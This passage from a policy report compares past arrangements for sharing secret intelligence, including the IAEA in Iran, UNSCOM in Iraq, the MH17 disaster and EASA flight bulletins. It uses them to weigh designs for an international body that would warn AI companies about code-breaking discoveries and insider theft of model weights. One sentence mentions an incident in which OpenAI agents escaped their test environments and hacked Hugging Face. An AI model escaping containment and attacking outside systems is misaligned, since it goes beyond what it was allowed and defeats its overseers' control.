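The research could become difficult to share inside a company. One Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. AI companies employ foreign experts, and few of them could get an American clearance. The companies would have to seek exemptions or leave key research to American staff.

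Outside experts may face similar limits. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian wrote that he understood the people who knew the details were "sworn to secrecy" and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. He also criticised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards. On 3 December, NIST told organisations to move faster, but its statement named no affected algorithm and did not appear to address the private discoveries.

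Some companies seem to have learned more than others. Soghoian cited posts by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet services company Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing. A smaller company with the same encryption might have only the public warning.

That warning was close to an action-only alert. It told organisations to replace older encryption but left out the weakness that made this urgent. Organisations could start work, but they couldn't tell which system to replace first. Experts began guessing at the weakness from the government's guidance, and bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply in value. Soghoian worried that a rushed upgrade could itself knock important systems offline.

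The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American systems. If it was already using the same weakness to read a hostile government's messages, it would have a reason to delay a public fix. There is no public evidence that it was. But the company couldn't check, and the agency couldn't explain a delay without revealing another secret.

The NSA's proposed first look could lead companies that expect to lose control of their findings to test their models less thoroughly or report only what they must. It would be safer to agree on the terms before anyone finds a weakness. The agreement could give the NSA 14 days to assess a report, let the company warn people in immediate danger and require a senior official to justify any longer delay.

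### Would restricting the research help?

The case for restriction is stronger for attacks on encryption than for many software flaws. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw overnight, but replacing encryption across banks, phones and government networks takes years. If a company publishes a practical attack before that work is finished, criminals and foreign intelligence services can use it. Unpublished notes are also dangerous if a spy can steal them.

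Even if a company keeps its discovery secret, a customer might use the company's commercial model to make the same discovery in an afternoon. Limiting customers' use of the model for code-breaking could reduce this risk without stopping the company's own research.

In a podcast that Reuters quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do it and who sees the results. VandeHei also approved of the cooperation, arguing that the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

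Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued against slowing research in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argued that cryptography becomes stronger when researchers test it. She favoured careful disclosure, but warned that nobody could assume discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

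Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells privacy technology based on cryptography, so she has a commercial interest in the field as well as expertise. Her argument is still persuasive, because if researchers stop looking for weaknesses, people will be left relying on encryption that someone else may already know how to break.

Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is probably true over several years, but even a short delay could help if organisations used it to replace vulnerable encryption.

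The available time may be very short. One Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese AI models were 90 days behind American ones. If American companies made the discoveries by the start of October, a Chinese company 90 days behind could make the same discoveries around the end of December. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, although their most critical systems should move sooner. Other organisations may take much longer. The 90-day estimate is for models in general, so a rival could find these particular weaknesses earlier or much later.

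A clearance requirement could use up that lead, because clearances commonly take months. If a company had to stop work until its mathematicians had clearances, a rival 90 days behind could overtake it. Letting existing teams continue under temporary access would cause less delay, but their foreign members might still have to leave.

The arguments for protecting methods are stronger than those for stopping research. A company can withhold a working attack, restrict its customers' models and improve its defences against theft while its researchers keep looking for weaknesses. Goldwasser's argument allows these precautions. It also allows a brief government review before publication, as long as the company can continue its research and warn the people who need to act.

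## How have international bodies handled intelligence that states would not release?

International bodies have usually had to work with whatever intelligence states would let them use. Nuclear inspectors in Iran treated secret reports as leads and looked for their own evidence. UN inspectors in Iraq took tips from governments and, after a spying scandal, stopped sharing any information in return. European aviation officials turn intelligence into public advice on where not to fly. Aviation is the closest match for AI because the warnings go to companies, which must then decide what to do.

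### Suspected weapons work in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna has inspectors, but no spies, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2005 American officials showed senior IAEA staff documents that had reportedly come from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The documents described a uranium-processing project, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile to carry a new payload.

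The agency wanted Iran to explain the documents, but in May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Its staff showed Iranian officials some of the documents. Iran called them forgeries and objected that it could not examine the originals.

The objection was fair, whatever Iran's motives. The agency had learned the value of seeing documents for itself in 2003, when it obtained copies of letters about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Within weeks its staff established that the letters were fakes, partly because one carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. But the states that supplied the Iranian material also had a reason to withhold the originals, because a file number or handwritten note might have led Iran to the person who copied them.

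The agency therefore checked the documents against satellite images, records of Iran's purchases, interviews and what Iran had told inspectors. It set out the basis for its concerns in a detailed annex in November 2011 (IAEA, 2011). Slavin (2011), a journalist, reported that the agency had drawn on material from ten member states and a foreign scientist who had worked on the programme. She found its evidence substantial for the years before 2003 but weak on how much work had continued after that.

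Information from ten states may be weaker evidence than it sounds. If six of them had learned of the work from the same defector, their six reports would count as only one independent source. Intelligence services hide their sources from the agency as well as the public, so its staff could not always check whether reports shared a source.

Iran kept denying the allegations. According to The Washington Times (2011), it told the IAEA that the missile studies, which showed a spherical payload inside a warhead, were part of an "animation game". At Iran's request, the agency publicly circulated Iran's explanatory note on the report in *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2011).

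The agency's rules for protecting secrets come from several agreements. Its statute lets each member decide what information to offer, and forbids staff to take instructions from any government or disclose confidential information they learn through their work. The standard agreements under which states accept inspections add a need-to-know rule. The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement introduced in 1997, requires the agency to have procedures for handling confidential information, secrecy terms in staff contracts and a process for dealing with breaches. The agency's 35-state board approves these arrangements and reviews them periodically.

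These rules mainly protect what states and companies reveal to inspectors. A state that supplies intelligence about another country can add its own conditions, as the owners of the laptop material did, which works much like originator control. No single government clears the agency's staff, so a state with a valuable source has to trust the agency's own rules or withhold its best material.

Corroboration let the agency publish findings on its own authority without releasing the originals, but it was too slow to help a company facing an imminent theft. Six years passed between the American briefing and the 2011 annex. The agency did not give its final assessment until December 2015, when it found a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, some work afterwards, and no credible signs of any after 2009.

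Physical evidence can settle some questions faster. In 2018 Israel stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear records and shared material from it with the agency. Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared, which gave them evidence that did not depend on trusting the stolen papers. This stronger evidence still did not win Iran's cooperation. In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it.

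### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. UNSCOM relied heavily on governments, which told it where to look and lent it experts and equipment, including a U-2 spy plane from the United States.

In January 1999 the Washington Post reported that the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect eavesdropping intelligence that the United States used in its efforts to undermine Iraq's government. The Institute for Public Accuracy later reprinted the passage. The next day, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials said they had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspections. The officials denied working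 with UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security units as part of a plan to overthrow him.

Both accounts could be largely true, because the units that guarded Saddam also helped to hide his weapons. An inspector might learn where to find missile parts from an intercepted call about moving a convoy, and a coup planner might learn from the same call where Saddam was sleeping. In March, however, the Post reported that American agencies had used UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to spy on Iraq's military without telling UNSCOM, which is harder to explain as a byproduct of the inspections.

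For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and now it had evidence. American and British airstrikes had already stopped inspections in December 1998, according to Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities*, and UNSCOM never returned. A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* linked that advice to the spying reports.

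In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Lynch (2000) reported in *Swede Hans Blix to Lead* that Council members still disagreed about how UNMOVIC should recruit staff and handle foreign intelligence when they chose the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix to lead it. Blix had run the IAEA for 16 years and preferred the IAEA's model. He told International Information Programs, a US government news service, that the IAEA's 600 safeguards staff were international civil servants with "the correct style".

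Blix's rule was that intelligence should flow only from governments to his inspectors. Governments could tell the inspectors where to look, but would get no private report in return and would learn the results when the Security Council did. When inspectors reached Baghdad in November 2002, he acknowledged that he could not rule out spies on his team, though he said he would order any intelligence agent off it.

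The arrangement gave a fairly independent test of the tips. In June 2003 Blix said that only three of the tips his team had followed up had led to anything, and none to weapons of mass destruction. By then the United States and Britain had invaded anyway. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007.

A one-way rule makes it easier for the inspected party to grant access, but it gives intelligence services less reason to help. A service that hears nothing back cannot learn privately that its source has started to invent things, and it may save its best leads for partners who share intelligence in return. UNSCOM's history suggests that the rule is worth having despite these drawbacks. AI companies would be slow to show their access records to an international body if they suspected that it would pass them to a foreign intelligence service.

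### What governments knew before MH17

Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 left Amsterdam for Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014. Its route crossed eastern Ukraine, where the army was fighting separatists backed by Russia. A Buk missile, which can reach airliners at cruising height, exploded beside the cockpit and killed all 298 people on board.

The danger was partly visible because separatists had shot down 16 Ukrainian military aircraft before MH17, according to DutchNews' *Buk missile brought down MH17, airspace should have been closed* (2015). But the two Dutch intelligence services had not identified a threat to airliners, and no foreign partner had warned them of one.

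The Dutch services were looking for a group that had both a weapon able to reach an airliner at cruising height and the intention to use it on one. They knew the Russian and Ukrainian armies had such weapons, but saw no sign that either meant to attack an airliner. The separatists clearly wanted to shoot down military aircraft, but the services believed the group had only short-range missiles. There had been reports that the separatists had captured a Ukrainian base with Buk systems, but several reliable sources indicated that those systems did not work.

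On 14 July someone shot down an An-26 military transport plane. Ukrainian officials said at a briefing in Kyiv that it had been flying at 6,200 metres, too high for the missiles the separatists were thought to have. Dutch military analysts doubted this because photographs and witnesses indicated that the missile had hit one engine and that the crew had time to parachute out. A powerful missile would probably have destroyed the plane in the air. On the morning of 17 July, a few hours before MH17 took off, the analysts circulated their conclusion that a large missile was unlikely.

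The analysts reasoned carefully about the An-26, but the test they applied to civil aviation did not account for accidental hits. A missile crew aiming at a military plane can hit an airliner, so a group could endanger passengers without wanting to kill any. The services also had no legal responsibility to investigate the safety of foreign airspace, and Dutch airlines had not asked them about eastern Ukraine.

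Some of what governments heard before the MH17 crash remained secret. In January 2015 the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, refused to publish the report of a diplomatic meeting held in Ukraine days before the crash, according to DutchNews' *Dutch prime minister won’t release MH17 diplomatic report* (2015).

### What the airlines were told

On 14 July Ukraine closed the airspace over the conflict up to 32,000 feet without explaining why. Its notice was in effect an action-only alert, and airlines could not tell from it whether the danger stopped at 32,000 feet. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet, which complied with the restriction but was still within range of the missile.

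Nearly everyone treated the open airspace as safe. The Dutch Safety Board, the independent body that investigated the disaster, counted 61 operators from 32 countries using the area between 14 and 17 July (*Buk surface-to-air missile system caused MH17 crash*). On the day of the crash, 160 airliners crossed it before Ukraine closed it completely.

The board concluded that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace beforehand. Its chairman, Tjibbe Joustra, also blamed airlines, other countries and international organisations for misjudging the risk. Malaysia Airlines had followed the rules. The Netherlands had no duty to advise it, even though the flight left from Amsterdam and most of the passengers were Dutch.

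A state at war has reasons to keep its airspace open, because airlines pay fees to cross it and closing it can look like an admission that the government has lost control. One of the 11 recommendations in the board's 2015 report was that states with information about threats in foreign airspace should share it promptly with everyone who has a safety interest, including other countries' airlines as well as their own.

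### The repository that closed

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global rules for air travel, first tried a central website. In April 2015, it announced that states, airlines and the public could use its new conflict zone repository (ICAO, 2015). Any state could voluntarily post a warning, including one about another country's airspace.

Some governments disliked the second kind of warning because it let others describe their territory as dangerous. Members also disagreed about what counted as a conflict zone and how ICAO would verify a claim. ICAO responded with a new procedure under which it would send each warning to the state whose airspace was involved and allow 72 hours for a reply before publishing it.

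Giving the state time to respond was courteous, but it would have been too slow for MH17. If a state had submitted a warning on the evening of 14 July 2014, after the attack on the An-26, Ukraine could have taken until the evening of 17 July to respond, but the missile struck that afternoon.

A year after the launch, Jackman's *Conflict Zones* (2016) described the repository as a searchable collection that included notices to pilots and aviation circulars, which states could publish without ICAO's help. Submissions all but stopped. In March 2017 ICAO decided to replace the repository with a page of links to national websites, and it closed that page at the end of the year. ICAO argued that airlines had enough alternatives by then, and a survey of airlines supported this. The Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019) traces this history and criticises ICAO for declining to press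 states at war to protect their airspace. ICAO had said that such a role would conflict with those states' sovereignty.

ICAO made more progress with its rules. The Dutch government's *Vliegramp MH17* (2024), a letter from ministers to parliament, lists the changes. States must now issue a notice about any conflict zone in their own airspace that describes the nature and extent of the threat. Airlines must assess the risk before flying over or near a conflict zone. States must also have procedures for sharing threat information with other states, but only where relevant and as far as possible, so a government can still withhold its intelligence. ICAO's latest manual, from 2023, adds criteria for closing airspace and advises states and airlines to take uncertainty seriously.

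ICAO has been bolder after an incident than before one. In May 2025, its council found that Russia had broken international air law in the destruction of flight MH17.

### Europe's public bulletins

The European Union built a system around shared conclusions. EU governments had no agreement to pool all their intelligence, and the system did not need one. As the Dutch Safety Board described it in 2019, a warning went through four steps:

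1. Airline associations told EU officials which areas worried them.
2. National representatives met behind closed doors, usually once a quarter, and used information from their intelligence services to agree a level of risk for each area.
3. If they rated the risk at medium or high altitudes as high, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafted a Conflict Zone Information Bulletin. Aviation authorities and airline associations checked the draft.
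4. EASA published the bulletin on its website, where any airline in the world could read it.

The bulletin can give an area, a range of altitudes and a recommendation without revealing which country's intelligence supported it. Countries with small intelligence services benefit from the work of larger ones. A Kenyan or Malaysian airline can use the bulletin without any security agreement with Europe. EASA cannot ban flights, so airlines decide whether to follow its advice.

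Airlines often found that the bulletins gave too little detail to decide whether to fly over an area. Advice from different governments could also conflict. In 2018 American officials told their airlines to avoid flying below 26,000 feet anywhere over Mali, while EASA reported a high risk only over the eastern part, below 25,000 feet. An airline from a third country had no way to tell whether the difference came from better intelligence, greater caution, or the way each side's relations with armed groups affected its own risk.

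Quarterly meetings also work better for long wars than for sudden ones. EASA had a faster channel, which it used in April 2018 to alert national authorities to possible air strikes on Syria. But the board found that news of abrupt changes still spread mainly through informal contacts.

The same weakness was exposed again on 8 January 2020, when Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq hours earlier and had left its airspace open. The United States had barred its own airlines from the area that night, but the order did not apply to Ukrainian airlines. The Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes* examines how states and airlines respond to such escalations.

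EASA set up an information-sharing platform in 2021 and shortened its consultations for urgent cases. On 24 February 2022, it issued a bulletin within hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to the Dutch government, it sent states and airlines more than 825 bulletins, notes and updates in 2023, about 16 a week, though that count doesn't measure safety. In December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines plane near Grozny, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. About two weeks later, EASA advised airlines to avoid western Russia.

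On 30 September 2026, EASA advised airlines to avoid part of Saudi Arabia's airspace at every altitude. Its reasons included the risk that air defences would misidentify an airliner, and falling debris from intercepted missiles (Xinhua, *EASA warns airlines to avoid parts of Saudi airspace amid regional escalation*, 2026). EASA gave airlines far more explanation than Ukraine's notice had in 2014. Nine days later, after Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Riyadh airport, EASA enlarged the area (Lo Nostro, *EU aviation body widens Saudi airspace warning after Houthi strikes*, 2026). In November it extended its warnings for most of the Middle East to 31 January 2027 (24 Orë, *Agjencia evropiane e aviacionit zgjat paralajmërimet për hapësirën ajrore*, 2026).

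The Saudi bulletins show that officials can update a public warning within days and explain it without naming a source. But the bulletins were based at least partly on publicly known attacks, so we can't tell from them how well EASA would do if its only evidence were a secret report.

### How the Dutch brief their airlines

The Netherlands added a confidential channel for the details that bulletins leave out. The government signed a covenant with the country's airlines in 2016 and replaced it in 2022 with one that has no end date. The official gazette, the Staatscourant, published the new text as *Convenant van 6 september 2022 tussen de Staat der Nederlanden, KLM* (2022).

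Both intelligence services take part, along with the national counterterrorism coordinator, the foreign ministry and the ministry responsible for aviation. The airline members are KLM, Corendon and TUI fly, and KLM also represents its subsidiaries, such as Transavia. Their representatives meet officials in an expert group, normally every three months. Each representative needs at least the government screening that Dutch law requires for sensitive aviation jobs. An independent airline pilot also attends at the request of the pilots' union.

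The services provide relevant intelligence, or a summary or analysis of it. Airlines, in turn, have to tell the group about threats they know of and how they are routing flights over conflict zones. If any member has specific information about an immediate threat to civil aviation, the airlines must hear about it at once, and the group can discuss it later.

The covenant is not legally enforceable. Its members agree to keep what they hear secret and to use it at their own risk. The services still have no mandate to look for dangers in foreign airspace, so they can share only what they come across in other work. The covenant also excludes information about identifiable people. Under a similar agreement, the services could warn AI companies that a foreign state was trying to obtain model weights, but could not name the engineer it had recruited.

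Dutch ministers told parliament in 2024 that the arrangement worked well and quickly, and that it was unique in the world. The expert group met nine times in 2023 and needed no emergency session. The airlines agreed that the information was useful, although much of this praise comes from the members' own evaluations. Ministers also rejected calls for a power to ban Dutch airlines from dangerous foreign airspace, citing legal and practical difficulties. They thought EASA's bulletins had more reach.

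Airlines elsewhere have varying access. When the Dutch Safety Board surveyed 36 airlines for its 2019 report, 29 said they could get information from their own country's intelligence services. Of the 12 governments that answered, only five said they also gave threat information to foreign airlines. This matters to passengers, who don't choose an airline for its government's intelligence. The covenant would not have helped the Dutch passengers on MH17 directly, because Malaysia Airlines is not a member. (It might have helped indirectly, since other airlines can see on a flight-tracking website when KLM starts avoiding an area.)

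### Lockerbie and the rule against warning only some travellers

The United States had already faced a dispute over who gets to hear a warning. On 5 December 1988, an anonymous caller told the American embassy in Helsinki that someone would try to bomb a Pan American plane flying from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. Aviation officials told the airlines two days later, according to JTA's *State Department Quotes Phone Threat by Abu Nidal Terrorist Organizaiton*. On 9 December, the State Department sent the warning to all its posts in Europe. The bulletin, printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of State Dept. Warning About Possible Bomb Threat*, was unclassified but marked for official use only.

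The embassy in Moscow posted the warning where Americans there could read it, but ordinary passengers elsewhere heard nothing. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The flight had begun in Frankfurt.

Many people concluded that officials had saved themselves. The State Department denied this and told a Senate panel that an extensive analysis of Pan Am's bookings, cancellations and no-shows supported its denial, according to The Herald's *Officials did not cancel trips on Lockerbie flight*. Investigators came to regard the call as a hoax that happened to precede a real attack, although a former Moscow embassy officer wrote in American Diplomacy's *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (2023) that its origin had never been fully explained. The unfairness remained even if the call was a hoax,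 because officials had taken it seriously enough to tell their colleagues.

Congress responded in 1990 by banning the practice of telling only selected travellers about a threat to civil aviation, unless the threat applies only to them. The State Department's version, the "no double standard" policy, is now in its Foreign Affairs Manual. If the department warns the official American community abroad about a threat that private citizens also face, it should generally give those citizens the same or similar information.

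The policy controls who hears a warning once officials decide to give one, but it does not require them to give one. An official who can't warn everyone without exposing a source may choose to warn nobody. If governments adopted a similar rule for AI companies, the exception for threats to particular people would still let an agency tell one company alone about its recruited engineer, but the agency could not brief only some of the companies that used a tampered software library.

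### How the three cases compare

| | Iran | Iraq | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the intelligence | At least ten states | Mainly the United States and its allies | National intelligence services, including those of states at war |
| What crossed the border | Documents and briefings, often with limits on copying | Tips, equipment and experts on loan | Before MH17, an altitude limit without a reason; now risk levels and advice |
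| Who acted | The IAEA's inspectors and board | UN inspectors and the Security Council | Airlines |
| What went wrong | Iran could not examine the originals, and proof took years | American agencies used the inspectors' access to spy | Nobody recognised the danger, and later warnings often followed an attack |

In all three cases, the states that held the intelligence kept control of it, but the international bodies differed in how much they needed from those states. The IAEA was accusing a government, which could demand proof, while EASA only has to persuade an airline to take a longer route. An airline can act on a plausible danger because a mistaken detour usually wastes only fuel and time.

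Aviation warnings are also easier to make public. Dozens of airlines may use the same stretch of sky, and many people can see the fighting beneath it, so advice to avoid it reveals little about any one source. Such advice is more like a warning about tampered software that many AI companies use than a warning about the recruited engineer.

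## How could an international AI alerting body warn companies?

In late 2026, as far as public documents show, no international body was responsible for passing urgent threat warnings to AI companies. Several bodies do related work and might take this on.

### Who might take on the job

The closest candidate for an international AI alerting body is a network of government AI institutes from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. When the network began in 2024, NIST listed its priorities as safety research, testing methods, common ways of interpreting tests, and "global inclusion and information sharing". Information sharing could have grown to include warnings, but after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the members would concentrate on measurement, with Britain as coordinator, and had renamed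 the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At their 2026 meeting in Seoul, members compared evaluation tools and discussed the difficulty of testing AI agents, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI (2026). Scientists who test models do not usually receive intelligence from spies in rival services, and China is not a member.

The United Nations has wider membership and growing interest in AI. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the UN's two AI bodies study and discuss AI. Its scientific panel gives governments a shared assessment of the evidence (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).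 Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in July as a two-day conference in Geneva (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). The panel has described particular incidents, but its account of the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face did not come out until September.

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share information about emerging threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a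 year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

The United States is the main obstacle to a strong UN role. US representative Michael Kratsios said at the September meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

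The G7 group of rich democracies has not filled the gap. Its leaders met AI companies at their June 2026 summit in France, but the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

The closest thing to an alert system is a channel between Washington and Beijing. In September the two governments agreed to set up what the White House called "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The United States had originally proposed it for incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).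 A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit, which covered human control of military decisions but added nothing about the channel.

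Even a well-staffed channel would do little to help a company with a spy among its employees. The channel connects governments, and Bessent expects each to report problems with its own country's models. A government that had recruited an engineer at a foreign AI company would not report him.

Academic proposals also tend to concentrate on other tasks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched an International AI Agency that would grow out of the institutes' network. It would run evaluations, develop safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to build. An alerting body could be much smaller, because it would need a duty desk and a list of phone numbers but no inspectors.

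### An infiltrated company in another country

Suppose the source in the rival service reports to one country, the holding state, and the recruited engineer works for an AI company in another, the home state. The engineer plans to copy the company's model weights in ten days. The holding state has never dealt with the company and cannot clear anyone there, but it has a security agreement with the home state. An alerting body now exists, with a desk staffed at all hours.

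A warning could reach the company in at least six ways. The table gives illustrative delays, measured from the holding state's decision to warn until the company can act.

| Design | What crosses the border | Likely delay | Who is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through the home state | The secret report, with limits on its use | 2 to 4 days, or longer if the company has nobody cleared | Companies whose home state is slow, unwilling or the threat |
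| Releasable version sent to all | A rewritten warning without the source | 1 to 8 days | Companies that cannot tell whether it concerns them |
| Action-only alert | An instruction and an end date | Half a day to 2 days | Companies that ignore unexplained instructions |
| Liaison officers in one building | Whatever each officer's government approves | Half a day to 2 days | Companies in countries without an officer |
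| Matching of hidden lists | Scrambled lists, then a count of matches | Hours, after months of preparation | Companies that have not enrolled, and suspects without a name |
| Company reports and open sources | Nothing secret | Hours after somebody files a report | Companies that have noticed nothing |

### Relay through the home state

In a relay, the holding state's intelligence service gives the report to its counterpart in the home state, which briefs a cleared person at the company. The alerting body can keep an up-to-date list of whom to call in each country and which companies have cleared staff, and follow up with anyone who fails to acknowledge a warning within, say, two hours. It does not need to read the report to do this.

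This is the only design that can lawfully give the company the engineer's name and the full reason for suspecting him. It also exposes the source to the most people. If five officials in the home state and three people at the company read the report, and each has a 1% chance of letting something slip, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 8%.

The home state's counterintelligence officers might also prefer to watch the engineer for six months and identify his handlers, while the company goes on trusting him with its model weights. The holding state could make its consent conditional on the company being briefed within 48 hours, but it could enforce this only by withholding future reports.

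The problem is worse if the home state itself recruited the engineer. A government might want a secret copy of a company's best model, or a secret way to alter it. Relaying the warning through that government would then alert the state behind the operation and leave the company uninformed.

Governments also have considerable power to act openly against their AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary used an export control to order Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. RUSI noted that the order showed users in allied countries could lose a model overnight. A company's foreign security chief could lose access just as suddenly, and foreign governments may hesitate to rely on a relay that runs through the same officials.

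### A releasable version for every company

The holding state could instead ask the alerting body to send every AI developer a version of the warning with the source removed. Nobody at the companies would need a clearance, and a company that its home state had failed to brief would still be warned. Agreeing on the text causes most of the delay.

Sending the warning widely only partly hides the target. Belfield thought international oversight of the most advanced AI could focus on the five to ten biggest developers, so there would be perhaps ten recipients, and the rival service knows which of them it has infiltrated. If it has recruited only one engineer in the industry, a warning about recruited engineers would reveal almost as much to it as naming the target.

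If the body includes developers from every country, some may be close to the rival's government, which would then get the warning the day it went out, even without a leak. A body limited to allies would avoid this but leave out a large part of the industry, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. A sensible compromise is to send general warnings, such as those about tampered software, to everyone, and let the state that holds the intelligence choose who receives anything that came from a human source.

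A vague warning can also harm innocent people. If it names the rival country, managers may distrust every employee born there. A government could send such a warning to make a foreign competitor lose some of its best researchers. The alerting body should therefore ask for precautions that apply to everyone with access to the weights, whatever their nationality.

### An action-only alert

Agreeing a text takes time, so the alerting body could write the instructions in advance. Companies and governments would settle on a short menu, for example:

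- require a second person to approve any bulk copying of weights
- block removable storage
- verify every outside software library before using it
- pause training and check the data

The holding state then has to approve only a company, a menu item and an end date. In the engineer's case, it would choose the first two items for 14 days. The choice of items still reveals a little, but much less than a paragraph would. This alert can also go straight to the company, which makes it the simplest remedy when the home state is the threat. The company would not learn that its own government was involved, so its staff would not have to choose between their employer and their country.

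Alerts sent directly to a company would not stay secret for long if its home state could order the company to hand them all over. Unannounced drills with the same instructions as a real alert would make the real one stand out less to the home state or the engineer.

Unexplained instructions are easy to abuse because nobody outside the sending government can check the reason. A state with its own AI industry could tell a foreign competitor to pause a training run. At the earlier illustrative figure of $2.4 million a day, a ten-day pause would cost the competitor $24 million. A state might also send a harmless false alert to learn how the company reacts. Unexplained alerts should therefore be limited to cheap precautions, and the sender should not get a report of what the company did.

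### Liaison officers in one building

A fourth design puts an officer from each participating country in the same building. Each officer can search only their own government's secret files and needs that government's approval for every decision. The alerting body owns the building and manages the duty roster, but has no shared database for a spy to copy. Europol, the EU's police agency, hosts national liaison officers in a similar way.

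In a shared building, the holding state's officer could ask the home state's officer in person whether anyone at the company can hear a Secret briefing that day. If so, the two could agree on who will give the briefing, where, and what the company may do afterwards. Ten countries that dealt with each other separately would need 45 two-way channels, but a shared building would give each of them one place to call. The officers would also get to know each other, which should make sharing easier.

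Round-the-clock cover would be expensive. Staffing one post day and night takes five or six people, so ten countries with one post each would need 50 to 60 officers for an office that might handle a few serious warnings a year. Most officers could work in the daytime and be on call at night.

An officer's questions can give secrets away. If an officer who has never mentioned a company suddenly asks a colleague about its cleared staff, the colleague learns that something is wrong there. If the company's home state is the threat, that one question could be enough to alert that state. The alerting body could reduce this risk by keeping the list of cleared contacts visible to everyone, so that nobody had to ask. Officers would also spy on each other, as diplomats do, and a government might send one mainly for that purpose.

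A company whose home state sends no officer gets nothing from this arrangement unless another country is willing to call it directly.

### Matching lists without showing them

Sometimes neither side can safely show the other its records. The state holding the intelligence has a list of people it believes work for a rival intelligence service, and the company has a list of the 60 people who can copy its model weights. Sharing the state's list would expose its intelligence, while sharing the company's list would show a foreign government whom to recruit.

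A technique called private set intersection can compare such lists without either side reading the other's. It is not enough for each side to replace the names with codes using the same public formula. Anyone who received the company's codes could run a few thousand likely names through the formula and see which codes came up. Private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret number on each side. In a version suited to an alerting body, the steps are:

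1. The company and the state turn each entry into a number, using the same public rule.
2. Each scrambles its own list with a secret number that it never shares.
3. They swap the scrambled lists. Each scrambles the other's list again with its own secret, then shuffles it.
4. Both send the twice-scrambled lists to the alerting body, which counts the entries that appear on both.

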